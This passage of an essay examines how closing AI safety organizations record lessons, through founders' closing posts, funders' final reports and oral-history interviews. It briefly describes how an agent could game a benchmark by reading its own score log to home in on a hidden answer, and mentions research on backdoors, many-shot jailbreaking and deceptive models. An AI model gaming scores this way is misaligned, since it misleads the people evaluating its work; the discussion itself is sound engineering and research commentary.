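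Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau spent much of early 2025 applying unsuccessfully for grants before an investor put in $125,000. They separated in October. Mehta began working with a second co-founder in November, and they separated in late January 2026. Both splits took time and legal work. More than half of the $125,000 was for computing and contractors, and the rest could not have paid two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Mehta suspects that a grant too small for the work can do more harm than good, because it keeps founders trying without giving them a real chance of success.

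In early 2026 Mehta made a last attempt to show that the system worked, partly by trying to improve its scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from the evaluation group METR. On each task, a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. The average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month, with about $30,000 of computing.

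Mehta removed outliers before calculating that average, and the system clearly beat the reference solution on only three of the seven tasks, so a few very high scores must have pulled the average up. Mehta ran the full set about 17 times and single tasks about 77 times, fixing problems along the way. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to these tasks, and Mehta reported no test on new ones. Still, the underlying model was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, so the improvement seems to have come from the software around it. Mehta found that the agent reliably got real results on six of the seven tasks, without cheating to get a high score.

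The other part was a web application that any researcher could use. In February a friend tried it and could not work out what to do. Mehta had spent months building features and shown them to very few people. Mehta was burned out and decided to stop unless somebody funded the work. Coefficient Giving considered a budget of $1 million but declined in April, citing a lack of research experience.

A newcomer who read this post could avoid several mistakes, for example by showing users a rough version in the first month, or by not trying to be the fundraiser, researcher and cloud engineer all at once. Mehta's appendix also describes how the system kept the agent, the program directing it and the working files in separate containers, and saved a snapshot whenever an agent made a decision. An experienced engineer could build something similar from it.

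They could not start from Coordinal's code, because there is no sign that Mehta released it. About 350,000 lines remain in what Mehta calls a hibernating organization, in case someone returns to them. Coordinal Research originally planned to keep the core system private, since others could use it to make AI more powerful. In its funding pitch, it promised to publish only the system's results, such as papers and benchmarks, and to give vetted safety researchers access to the system. The concern was reasonable in 2025, but it matters less now that similar tools are widely available.

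### When newer models overtake the work

Mehta doubted that the code would have stayed useful for long. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with AI agents, made an early version of Coordinal's system redundant. Claude Code later gained nearly all the features of a small program Mehta had written to manage several agents at once. By the time Mehta wrote the post, new models matched or beat the RE-Bench scores. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that search the literature, propose a way to fix a fault in a model, train the model and test the result. The agents significantly reduced ten kinds of fault. The researchers published their code, so anyone who wants to automate safety research today has a better starting point than an unfinished system from early 2026.

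Some of Mehta's engineering lessons should stay useful for longer, such as stopping the agent from reading the log of its own scores. If a task has a hidden answer between 1 and 1,000, and the log shows whether each guess was closer than the last, an agent could find the answer in a small number of guesses without doing any of the research. A more capable model would probably spot this trick sooner, so the lesson becomes more important as models improve.

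Lessons about funding can go out of date as quickly as code. Mehta was pessimistic about starting new organizations because nonprofits effectively had one big funder to convince. That funder later made its very large grant to Resolution, which launched only two months after Coordinal's rejection. Mehta may still be right about small, unproven teams, but a founder in 2027 would need to check whether funding conditions have changed before relying on advice from early 2026.

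*Retrospective* (Elverlin, 2023) describes an earlier startup with a similar problem. Søren Elverlin's company, AISafety.com, planned to automate office work with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and to collect data for safety research along the way. The team noticed that GPT-3 could not copy certain human decisions. For example, if a customer wanted delivery by a date the company would just miss, an experienced employee would see that the order was very profitable and bend the rules, but GPT-3 would not. Elverlin thought language models in general might be unable to reason strategically, which would affect estimates of when they could become dangerous.

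Experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 had not been capable enough. At about the same time, the startup's main customer began building its own version, and Microsoft was planning to add language models to Office. Elverlin stopped in April 2023 after 18 months. He had spent about $55,000 of his own money and received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Unlike Mehta, Elverlin put code online for a Microsoft Outlook add-in and a cloud program. Nobody seems to have reported using either, which is unsurprising because the software was written around one customer's documents. The account of the failed theory is more valuable because it describes a limit that disappeared with the next model. That example is useful to anyone who sees a current model fail at something and suspects the limit is permanent.

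### What founders leave out

Burnout limits what founders write, as JJ's notice shows, and probably also affects which closures get a post. A founder who ended on bad terms with colleagues, or who needed a new job immediately, has less reason to spend a week explaining what went wrong. The published accounts may therefore describe friendlier and better organized endings than most closures have.

Hindsight makes some lessons sound more certain than they are. Mehta wishes the RE-Bench work had started six to ten months earlier, since funders respond to clear results. But Coefficient Giving declined after those results existed, and if the work had started ten months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 would not yet have been available. Mehta also advises founders to trust their gut about co-founders, but people remember doubts that proved right more easily than ones that came to nothing.

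Predictions written down beforehand are a useful check on closing posts. Coordinal's pitch listed four likely causes of failure, including weak AI models, high computing costs and skeptical researchers. It did not mention trouble between co-founders or competition from AI companies, both prominent in its closing post. Elverlin recorded a 20% chance of success in November 2021, but his grant application put the chance of failure at 60%. He did not explain the difference. He may have made the estimates at different times or meant different things by success, but a funder who saw both numbers might wonder how optimistic other applications are.

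Courtesy to colleagues keeps some of the detail newcomers would most want out of these posts. Mehta shared the post with both former co-founders before publishing it and gave only "standard reasons" for the splits. That was fair to two people who had acted in good faith, and naming their faults might have harmed their careers. But readers learn to separate sooner without learning which warning signs to look for. The Center for AI Policy's former fellow left out staff disagreements for similar reasons.

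Founders may also be more cautious because they hope for future funding and tend to look for their next job in the same small field. JJ left open the possibility of reopening, and Mehta's investor keeps a claim on any revived Coordinal. Arkose had used almost the same survey result a few weeks earlier to ask for $200,000, so it had chosen the figure partly to persuade donors. Despite these pressures, JJ and Mehta both criticized how funders communicate.

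The hope of restarting is sometimes realistic. Elverlin expected his company to change direction, and AISafety.com is now a directory of resources for people interested in AI safety. *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety* names him as the project's owner and funder, and a draft of the site's *About us* page gives its budget as about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Readers' questions can correct some of these faults, so founders should probably answer comments if they can spare an hour. One commenter objected to Mehta's regret about refusing to estimate how much Coordinal would reduce the risk of catastrophe, arguing that such numbers are arbitrary. Mehta replied that one potential funder had turned Coordinal down over this, and reworded the lesson to say that compromising would have been worth it to get the resources. Another reader suggested that Elverlin could have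 done the customer's work by hand at first, to see whether anyone would buy the service. Elverlin agreed that this might have let the startup fail faster.

### What a useful closing post contains

None of these founders covered everything that a successor would want to know. A post that combined the best parts of their accounts would include:

- **A short history with numbers.** Give the dates, the number of staff, the money raised and what it paid for, as Mehta did.
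- **The reasons for closing, including what funders said and when.** The delay at the Long-Term Future Fund was the most useful part of AI Safety Support's story.
- **Results that a stranger can interpret.** Arkose gave its response rate beside its result, which lets readers work out the range of possible answers.
- **The original plan and forecasts.** A link to the old grant application lets readers see which problems the founders expected.
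- **Advice for someone's first week.** Arkose's tips on talking to professors belong here, along with what the best and worst attempts had in common.
- **What happens to each service, file and unfinished promise.** Name the new owner, or say that there isn't one yet.
- **What the post leaves out, and why.** One sentence about confidential matters tells a successor what to ask about privately.
- **Two people to contact.** Give their personal email addresses.

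## Final reports to funders: the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund

Founders write closing posts voluntarily, but a funder can make a final report a condition of the grant and so get an account from people who would never write one unprompted. Outsiders benefit only if the funder asks useful questions and somebody publishes the answers.

People easily confuse three documents about a grant. A funder may publish its reasons for making the grant, usually before the work has produced any results. The grantee may send the funder a private update on its progress and spending, and may also publish a final report on what it did and found. Of the three, only the public final report gives people outside the funder access to what the grantee learned.

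The Long-Term Future Fund, which ran from 2017 to 2026, often explained candidly why it made its grants. In their report *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described 18 grants worth $982,469. One manager called a $100,000 grant toward a PhD "quite marginal" and listed reasons it might be a bad idea. JJ received $25,000 to keep advising new researchers for six months while AI Safety Support's future was unclear. The report shows why the managers trusted JJ, but they wrote it before they could know how many people JJ would advise or which advice would help. They later noted in one entry that the researcher Dan Hendrycks had not taken up $10,000 for a competition to build better measures of happiness.

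### What funders ask for at the end

The Long-Term Future Fund belonged to EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre required every grantee to send a progress report on how they had spent the grant money. The fund's managers evaluated past work in detail only when someone applied for another grant, because many grants were too small to justify the effort. The fund does not seem to have published the progress reports, and it is unclear what happened to grantees who sent nothing.

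Manifund's written rules are firmer. The Manifund *Grant Agreement* that one researcher signed in March 2026 requires a progress report every six months and a final report at the end, but only if Manifund asks for them. The grantee must also make any funded research public. If the grantee breaks any of the terms, Manifund may stop payments or demand money back. Manifund posts final reports on public project pages, and on its report form it asks for the results, any major changes from the proposal and a breakdown of spending.

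However, the grant period ends only when the grantee marks the project as complete. A grantee who forgets to do this can delay the final report for years without missing an obvious deadline.

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, program officers mainly check on progress by phone or by asking for specific information, and written requirements vary by grant. Some of its money passes through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sometimes needs a final report for regulatory reasons. Coefficient Giving usually doesn't see these reports and advises grantees to spend minimal time on them. That advice is sensible for a busy nonprofit, but a closing organization could submit a final report that nobody who understands its research reads.

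By default, Coefficient Giving publishes a short account of each grant's purpose and its reasons for making the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, from before the foundation changed its name, explains that communications staff drafted the page after the foundation approved a grant, and the grant's investigator then checked it. The grantee sometimes suggested corrections.

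The Survival and Flourishing Fund's reporting requirements are harder to establish. A related company, Survival and Flourishing .Com, leaves space in its standard terms to list the reports it wants, so the requirements probably vary by grant. There is no obvious public collection of final reports from the fund's grantees, and no clear public rule about what happens if a grantee doesn't submit one.

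Public funders outside AI safety can be much more demanding. UK Aid Match's *Project Completion* (2024), a form for charities that receive British government money for overseas development, gives grantees three months after a project ends to report on its whole history. They must write for a reader who knows nothing about the project, which is what a successor would need. UK Aid Match (2024) also asks for an honest account of difficulties and for lessons that could help similar projects. Grantees score themselves against each target, and the fund's manager makes the final assessment. It is unclear whether UK Aid Match publishes the reports or how it deals with missing ones.

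The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Canada's public funder of development research, ties payments to reports. Its *Managing funds* explains that IDRC releases interim payments only after approving the work due by then. *The Grant Agreement* counts technical reports among a project's outputs and points grantees to IDRC's open access rules.

### Public write-ups become optional

*Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, November 2021) told applicants that they could decline a public report. The term is misleading because it meant the fund's explanation of a grant, not the grantee's account of the results. Declining would very rarely affect the chance of funding for individuals and new organizations, but it might count slightly against established organizations.

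Several people had told the managers they weren't applying because they did not want a write-up. They might worry about future employers, for example, or be asking for help with their mental health. The managers thought funding more people was worth the loss of openness.

Some donors disagreed. One suggested publishing totals by type of grant, such as the amount spent on mental health support, without naming anyone. In reply, abergal welcomed the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even a broad category. After FTX collapsed a year later, another commenter asked whether the managers still expected people to trust funds that did not show where the money went.

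The donors wanted to know whether their money was well spent, but the change also makes knowledge harder to preserve. A researcher can ask a grantee what happened only if they know the grant existed.

### A follow-up of 23 grants

A few months before the rule changed, Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had achieved. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each one on Google and on two forums where people in the field post, the EA Forum and LessWrong, then compared the results with the grant's purpose. Sempere left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

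| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

On these judgments, 11 of the 23 grants went at least as well as expected. Another six left little trace online, so the number could be as high as 17. Those six received more than a third of the money, so even a page from each grantee would have made the fund's record much clearer.

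Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. One grantee ran a community center in Moscow with a website in Russian. He told Sempere that the $50,000 grant had kept the center open until 2020, when it became self-supporting.

In the follow-up, grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed also seemed to do much better. This lesson for funders is only suggestive, because there were so few grants and the judgments were so quick.

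Much of the detail is still private. Sempere assessed every grantee and showed the assessments to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful. Sempere did not publish them because a bad review might hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of the judgments could be wrong. The managers' response is decent evidence that someone used the assessments, though nobody has reported a funding decision that changed because of them.

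Sempere mostly used the fund's public explanations and whatever the grantees had put online. The grantees had also sent reports to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Sempere suggested that these could help partly automate such evaluations. That would be much easier now, since an AI model can read a few hundred reports in minutes.

### What Manifund's grantees write

Robert Long is a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. In his 2023 funding request, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, he asked for $12,000 to cover five weeks' salary. He planned to write a strategy for research on the subject and spend more time on experiments. Joel Becker, one of the experts who receive a budget from Manifund to distribute, contributed $7,200, or 120 hours at $60 an hour. Becker wanted Long to spend less time on interviews and job applications.

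The final report has only a few sentences. Long apologized for the slow update and called the grant "absolutely clutch". He said he had used the time to finish a paper with Ethan Perez on using what AI systems report about themselves as evidence of whether they matter morally. He added that the work had grown into a small research program, and pointed to a 2024 paper on whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection.

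A researcher new to the subject would learn which two papers to read and that one led to the other. A funder might learn that a few weeks' pay can help finish a paper already under way. But Long did not mention the strategy document, so a reader can't tell whether he wrote it, and he did not describe any failed experiments. The effect of the money is also hard to judge, since Becker had thought Long didn't really need it.

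Timaeus, the research group that later merged into Resolution, wrote a much more useful report. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it had proposed several projects that would apply its research on how structure forms inside neural networks during training. It asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, although other funders also supported its work. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) tells readers what became of each of the four projects:

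- **Better tests of AI models.** Timaeus did not publish its main project on this. Other researchers had taken up some of the key ideas, including a statistical method from exam design, so finishing it became less valuable. Some of the remaining ideas went into a later paper.
- **Detecting backdoors,** which are hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off. Timaeus never built its detector. Somebody else completed a similar project successfully with a closely related method, the Bayesian influence function, which estimates how training examples affect a model's behavior.
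- **Whether a preference for simple solutions could make models deceptive.** This work led to a position paper, and Timaeus is continuing research that grew out of it.
- **Many-shot jailbreaking,** which means getting a model to break its rules by first showing it many examples of a model doing so. Timaeus did not do this project but studied related questions in another one.

Someone planning a backdoor detector could save weeks by reading this report, because they would learn that a working method exists. They would still have to find the study themselves, since Timaeus gave neither its name nor a link. They could also ask about the unpublished tests while the people who remember them are still at Resolution. The report took perhaps an hour or two to write and appeared more than a year after the funded work stopped.

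In an earlier final report on Manifund, Timaeus went through the goals in its 2023 proposal and named papers that had come out of them. Following the proposal this way makes a report quick to write and easy to check, and makes it harder to leave out planned work that never happened.

Other final reports contain almost nothing. Lucy Farnik, who studies the inner workings of language models, wrote in one that the previous update was meant to be the last and that all the money had gone on salary. The useful information was in that earlier update, where Farnik explained that interpreting a model's goals had proved out of reach and described turning to easier questions, such as how models represent grammar.

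Grantees sometimes also publish a longer account elsewhere. *SB-1047 Documentary* gives a month-by-month timeline and explains how a film about a California AI safety bill took 27 weeks and cost $157,000, instead of the planned six weeks and $55,000. These figures could be more useful to someone budgeting a documentary than any funder's reasons for supporting the film.

Readers cannot easily get an overview of such results. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, with the amounts and many of the reasons but no outcomes. For example, it shows $15,000 for Coordinal Research in April 2025 but not that Coordinal has stopped work.

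### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced that they were closing it. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons: other funders now make the kind of small grants that few people offered in 2017, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and many of the grants they liked best had been legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

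The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to give about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with different staff. According to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the new fund concentrates on AI safety research and governance.

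The managers copied into Lightcone Commons almost all the unfinished applications whose applicants had agreed to this, and told the applicants that they didn't need to reapply. They also promised to tell anyone whose application they passed to the new fund. Having to start over could easily have delayed a small nonprofit's funding by months.

They also passed on some of their experience. One former manager plans to advise the new fund, and others will keep making grants part-time elsewhere. According to the closing post, the successor has a new name because the old fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. If that is right, an adviser who can discuss a doubtful application is more useful to the new staff than the old files. But the arrangement relies on one person, as the Center for AI Policy's did.

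EA Funds has not announced what will happen to the old fund's records. Its July 2021 explanations were still online in August 2026, and Longterm Wiki, an outside site, has copied entries from the public list of grants. The private progress reports are presumably still with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which continues to run EA Funds.

Those reports could help show whether a fund should back a project that one manager loves and the others doubt, a question one of the managers had wanted to study. The managers scored each proposed grant from −5 to +5 and sometimes disagreed sharply, so their scores could be compared with the results. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and the new fund would be well placed to make it.

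The Centre can't publish all the reports without asking, because grantees wrote them only for the funder. It could email past grantees to ask whether it may publish their reports, share them privately with other funders, or do neither. The managers already had permission to share many live applications, so the idea would not be strange to people in the field. The Centre should send the email soon, while most of the addresses still work.

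EA Funds said in its launch announcement that the new fund aims to publish quarterly reports on what it supports and why, which would make it more open than its predecessor was in its later years. The reports would again give the funder's reasons for its grants, so outsiders would still need grantees to publish what happened afterward.

### Getting people to report, honestly

A reporting requirement is most useful for people who are tired or embarrassed, or who have already moved on. Timaeus apologized for being late, and Farnik had forgotten to close the project, but both eventually wrote something because their project pages were still open and a report was due. The requirement is less effective at getting people to describe failures.

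Public reports help grantees raise money, which gives them a reason to make their work look good. Manifund (2025) advertises its public write-ups partly as a way to help grantees raise money, and thinks early comments from its experts probably helped Timaeus win a later grant. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) quotes a comment from Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus agreeing with this.

Funders also have a reason to look for good news. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), which asked donors for at least $2 million, quoted Long's enthusiastic phrase and reported that Long had gone on to found Eleos AI, which assesses the welfare of AI models. Manifund had asked Claude to rank its past grants by how well they turned out, and used most of the top choices as examples. This put old grant records to use, but a funder looking for successes will tend to skip the reports that would help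 another researcher avoid a mistake.

The time it takes to write a report matters most for small grants. One of Manifund's experts gave $719 to the software project whose agreement is described above. At Becker's rate of $60 an hour, that would pay for about 12 hours of work, and a careful report could take half of that time. A few sentences and a link to the code would be enough for a grant of that size.

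The larger problem when an organization closes is that the funder loses most of its influence after the last payment. Anthropologists who receive the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Dissertation Fieldwork Grant* and fail to report without a good excuse become ineligible for further support. That penalty is serious for a young academic but doesn't matter to a nonprofit that is about to close. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, releases the second payment of a two-year grant only after it has approved the interim reports. But the final report is due two months after the grant ends, when a closing nonprofit may have no staff left. Manifund could in theory demand its money back, but the recipients would already have spent it.

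Some funders therefore keep back part of the grant. CEPF's *Template Grant Agreement* (2021) allows CEPF, a conservation fund, to withhold up to 10% until it has approved the final reports. Project Catalyst's *Funded Projects accountability overview* sets a similar rule for some technology grants, with the final payment depending on a closing report and a video. CEPF's *Final Project Report* on one farming project says that the work started late and fell out of step with the growing season, so the staff could not measure the results on time. It is impossible to tell whether withholding money made the report more honest, but the grantee evidently still reported bad news.

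Holding back 10% of a grant is too much for a five-person nonprofit. If the grant covers a year of spending, that is more than a month's money, withheld just when the staff need their last salaries. The funder could instead pay a small separate fee for the report, though none of the AI safety funders described here appears to do this. Twenty hours of work at $60 an hour would cost $1,200. Paying that to each of the 23 grantees in Sempere's follow-up would have cost $27,600, or about 3% of what the fund gave them.

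Some people are more willing to talk than to write. The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, a British funder, says in *Our Support* that it accepts reports written for someone else, holds a conversation at the end of each grant and asks to hear about failures. A burned-out founder might manage a half-hour phone call, which their funder could write up and, with the founder's permission, publish.

A funder that asks for a report later can also learn about results that did not exist when the grant ended. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs its own small grants program, and its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* presents grantees' accounts in their own words, one and three years on. Many grantees had not replied, and some had found the request in their spam folder. A fee would probably improve the response if the funder pays it to the person who writes the report, since the nonprofit's bank account may have closed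 by then. The funder should pay once the person has answered every question, whether or not it likes the answers.

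## Recorded interviews: two AI safety projects and a university AI department

If a burned-out founder agreed to have a phone call with a funder recorded and kept, the recording could help other people too. Historians call this method oral history, and small AI safety organizations have hardly used it. Two interview projects in the field asked researchers for their views on AI risk, but a university computing department offers a better model for recording how an organization worked.

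### How oral history differs from other interviews

The Oral History Association's *Oral History Best Practices* (2018) names four key elements: preparation, interviewing, preservation and access. Podcasters and pollsters also prepare and interview, but they rarely arrange for someone to keep the full recording for people who may have quite different interests 20 years later.

Keeping a recording that long makes consent more important. The US National Park Service's *Considering Legal and Ethical Issues* lists informed consent as a key element of an ethical relationship with an interviewee. Interviewees should know before the recording starts who will keep it, who may use it and whether they can withdraw anything they say.

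The usual arrangements differ roughly like this, though individual projects vary:

| Interview | Main purpose | What the interviewee agrees to | Chance to correct the transcript | Where the recording goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral history | Leave a first-hand account for later users | Storage and later use, on written terms | Usually | An archive or library |
| Podcast | Inform or entertain listeners now | Publication of the episode | Rarely | The publisher's feed, for as long as it lasts |
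| Survey interview | Compare many people's answers | Use in one study, often without names | Rarely | The researchers' files, which they may later delete |
| Exit interview | Help an employer learn from someone who is leaving | Private use by the employer | Rarely | A personnel file, often only as notes |

The exit interviews that Wilson recommends would come close to oral history if someone recorded and archived them. The interviews' format matters less than their terms. Oxford University, for example, released its oral history interviews, *Oxford Women in Computing*, as a podcast.

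### The University of Edinburgh's project

AI research at Edinburgh began in 1963 with a small group under Donald Michie. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh AI history highlighted at the History of AI in Europe* (2024) describes a history project that followed the 60th anniversary celebrations. Chris Williams, a professor at the university, led the project and worked with Vassilis Galanos and Xiao Yang.

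The University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* lists seven interviews from 2024. One is with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize later that year for work on neural networks. In March 2026 the team still listed two more interviews as forthcoming. Its procedure is simple enough for a small nonprofit to copy:

1. The team invited each person to take part.
2. It gave those who accepted an information sheet and a consent form, which they completed before the interview.
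3. It recorded the conversation. Hinton's lasted just over an hour.
4. It prepared a transcript, which the interviewee checked and corrected.
5. It published the approved transcript on the project's website, with the audio for six of the seven people.

A nonprofit could use a one-page consent form on which interviewees state whether it may publish the audio, the transcript or neither, whether it may use their names, and whether anything should stay private until a certain date. The nonprofit should also deposit the interviews in an archive.

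David Willshaw, who studied neural networks at Edinburgh around 1970, was the only interviewee whose recording the University of Edinburgh (2024) did not publish. The university edited his transcript for clarity. At the end of the interview, Galanos had told Willshaw that the team would send him the transcript to approve. People probably speak more freely when they have that control, but readers can't compare the edited text with what Willshaw said.

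The project's cost is hard to establish. In *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024) thank the university's School of Informatics for supporting Yang part-time from February to July 2024, but don't give a sum. The project also collected older material and produced the paper, so even a total would not show what the seven interviews alone cost.

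The hour of recording is a small part of the work. Orozco-Espinel (2024) points out in *Doing Oral History Is Slow Work. Can Artificial Intelligence Help? (Part 1)* that someone first has to choose the interviewees, build relationships with them and prepare. Afterwards, someone has to transcribe and index the recordings, perhaps edit them, and place them in an archive.

### What the Edinburgh interviews preserved

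Hinton told the University of Edinburgh (2024) about an experiment from around 1973 that he never published. Other students had said that neural networks were no good because they couldn't do recursion, in which a program interrupts one task to carry out another of the same kind and then picks up where it left off. Hinton built a network that drew a capital I by drawing a T and then adding a stroke across the bottom. The network used the same neurons for both letters, so it needed a short-term memory of what it had been doing before it started the T. The system worked, but Hinton thinks nobody understood his talk about it.

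A couple of years before the interview, Hinton found a printout from the program. He would like to publish the work but would first have to write the program again. The interview preserves the idea, the reason nobody took it up, and the fact that the printout exists. Anyone who wanted the details would still need the printout, and probably Hinton's help. A closing team could also use interviews to learn which old files are worth saving while somebody can still find them.

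Fifty-year-old memories also contain mistakes. Austin Tate, who came to Edinburgh as a doctoral student in 1972, described the world's leading AI centers of that time in an interview (University of Edinburgh, 2024). When Galanos suggested Carnegie Mellon University, Tate replied that it came a little later. After the interview, Tate accepted that Carnegie Mellon had been an early pioneer and explained that his own contact with it began in the early 1980s. The team kept his original answer and added the correction in brackets.

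Interviewees can correct only the errors they notice. Hinton recalled meeting Tate again "when he was a full professor in Bristol," but Tate had told Galanos two months earlier that he had been in Edinburgh since 1972. Perhaps Hinton only meant that they met in Bristol. A team that compares its transcripts can spot apparent contradictions like this while it can still ask the people involved.

Some differences between interviews are real disagreements worth keeping. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published an official review criticizing British AI research, and Edinburgh's robotics researchers did not get their funding renewed. Tate blamed the review for much of the five or six lean years that followed. Willshaw thought an inquiry was justified because Michie's group had asked for an enormous grant, and that the inquiry would not have happened if Michie had been less ambitious.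 Willshaw also admitted that he was away from Edinburgh between 1974 and 1984 and didn't know enough about the effects. Someone who heard only one of these interviews would get a simpler explanation of why the funding stopped.

It is unclear whether other researchers have used the recordings. The project's own short history relies mainly on an earlier written account and a 2023 lecture and cites none of the interviews.

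### Vael Gates's conversations with AI researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, who later ran Arkose, interviewed 97 AI researchers. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains the first 11 conversations. Gates recruited these researchers by cold email and paid them to talk on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. Gates explained some reasons to worry about the long-term risks of AI and asked for their reactions. The transcripts were anonymous, but two of the researchers later agreed to be named.

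Gates did not originally plan to publish the other 86 transcripts, which belonged to an academic study. Gates later started the AI Safety Field Building Hub with money from the FTX Future Fund. Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* reports that the Hub released 72 of the 86, all those whose interviewees gave permission. It also published an analysis of the answers and an interactive guide to the arguments. The Hub did this work in about six months, and by early 2023 it was closing as its funding ran out.

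Soon after the first release of the transcripts, a commenter who was working on projects for AI researchers outside the safety field wrote that the interviews had already helped in deciding how to present those projects. This is only one person's report, but few of the other records that AI safety organizations have left behind have even that much evidence of use.

Gates hoped to interest researchers in AI safety as well as to learn what they thought, whereas an oral historian would try to avoid influencing the interviewee's opinions. Gates followed up five or six months later to see whether the conversations had worked. Of the 82 people who replied, 42 reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 said they had taken new actions in their work.

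### "Big Picture AI Safety"

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer worked from a standard list of questions but could reword them and ask follow-up questions. The list covered what the first human-level AI might look like, how AI could cause a catastrophe, how the field might prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made. The questions changed gradually as participants gave feedback.

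The interviewer usually wrote up a conversation one to four months later, but wrote up one early interview a year later. The project acknowledges that participants may have changed their minds in that time. When an organization is closing, the greater risk is that after a year nobody will be left to check the transcript, because the staff will have new jobs and new email addresses.

The project summarizes the answers by theme, with quotations and counts. For example, seven people thought the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four leaned toward something quite different. The other six may have had opinions too, since not every conversation covered every topic. One chart shows how many major breakthroughs participants thought were still needed, but the interviewer asked only some of them and inferred the others' answers from "the vibe of the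 conversation." The interviewer disclosed this, but readers would need the full transcripts to check those guesses.

Both projects recorded opinions about AI risk and did not set out to record the history of any organization. Nothing they published explains why a particular team abandoned a project, who made the decision, how the team spent its grant or where it left its data. *Big Picture AI Safety* comes closest with its question about mistakes, but the answers concern the whole field, such as being too insular or neglecting policy, and would not help a new director understand why an earlier group failed.

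### When an organization closes

No interview project seems to have begun because an AI safety organization was closing. The final report on the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, comes fairly close. Sandberg (2024) writes that the report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, can be seen partly as an oral history, but that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Sandberg worked at the institute and received comments from colleagues, but the report gives his own perspective and reads more like a memoir than a set of interviews.

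The Future of Humanity Institute (2024) deposited the report in Oxford's research archive four days before closing, so access to the report does not depend on the institute's website.

Interviews might have preserved the university's side of its dispute with the institute. Sandberg blames much of the institute's decline on the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy, and says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account. He accepts that the institute also put too little effort into university politics. The administrators who handled those emails may remember the problem differently, but a report by the institute's own staff was unlikely to include their version.

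Some facts about the Future of Humanity Institute had become uncertain by the time it closed. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats a story that the institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, won over its first donor after sitting next to him at a university dinner, but warns that the details are hazy after 20 years. When a nonprofit closes after three years, its staff can still check their memories against their emails and calendars.

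### Missing voices and legal caution

Interviewers naturally begin with people who are easy to find and happy to talk. Many participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* criticized MIRI, but the project includes nobody from MIRI. The interviewer approached several of its staff, but none was available. Edinburgh's project started too late to interview Michie, who died in 2007, though its website links to a 2002 interview with him.

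When a nonprofit closes, the most important person missing from its recorded interviews may be someone who left early, as two founding members of the Center for AI Policy did. An outside interviewer would be more likely to persuade such people to talk. Each should be able to speak separately and decide what to release.

Former staff may also have legal reasons to say little. They might have signed confidentiality agreements, or worry that criticizing a named funder could lead to a defamation claim. Gates could protect people by removing their names because there were nearly a hundred of them. That would hardly work in a five-person nonprofit, where a remark about payroll is enough to identify the operations manager.

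An archive can instead agree to keep an interview private for, say, ten years. This protects people while they look for work in the same small field, but a court may still be able to order the archive to hand over the recording. Interviewers should explain this risk before they start and leave out anything that would be dangerous if it became public.

Getting permission to publish an interview can take longer than recording it. AI Impacts interviewed researchers about the evidence that AI could cause human extinction and, according to the project's page, is still waiting for permission to publish more summaries. A closing team can't wait indefinitely, so it should agree on a deadline for corrections before recording, and name someone outside the organization to hold any unapproved interviews privately after that date.

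### Tacit knowledge or talk about it

An interview can easily miss tacit knowledge. If an interviewer asked Ana, from the fictional Slipcheck project, how she scores an AI agent's apology, she would probably just repeat her one-sentence rule.

Recording Ana at work would be better. The interviewer could give her 20 borderline reports and ask her to score them aloud, stopping her whenever a decision seemed surprising. Her successor could score ten of the reports before listening to the recording and the other ten after hearing her discuss the first ten. If the successor agreed with Ana more often on the second ten, and the two sets were about equally difficult, the successor probably learned something from the recording. Twenty reports would give only a rough answer, but most handovers produce less evidence than that.

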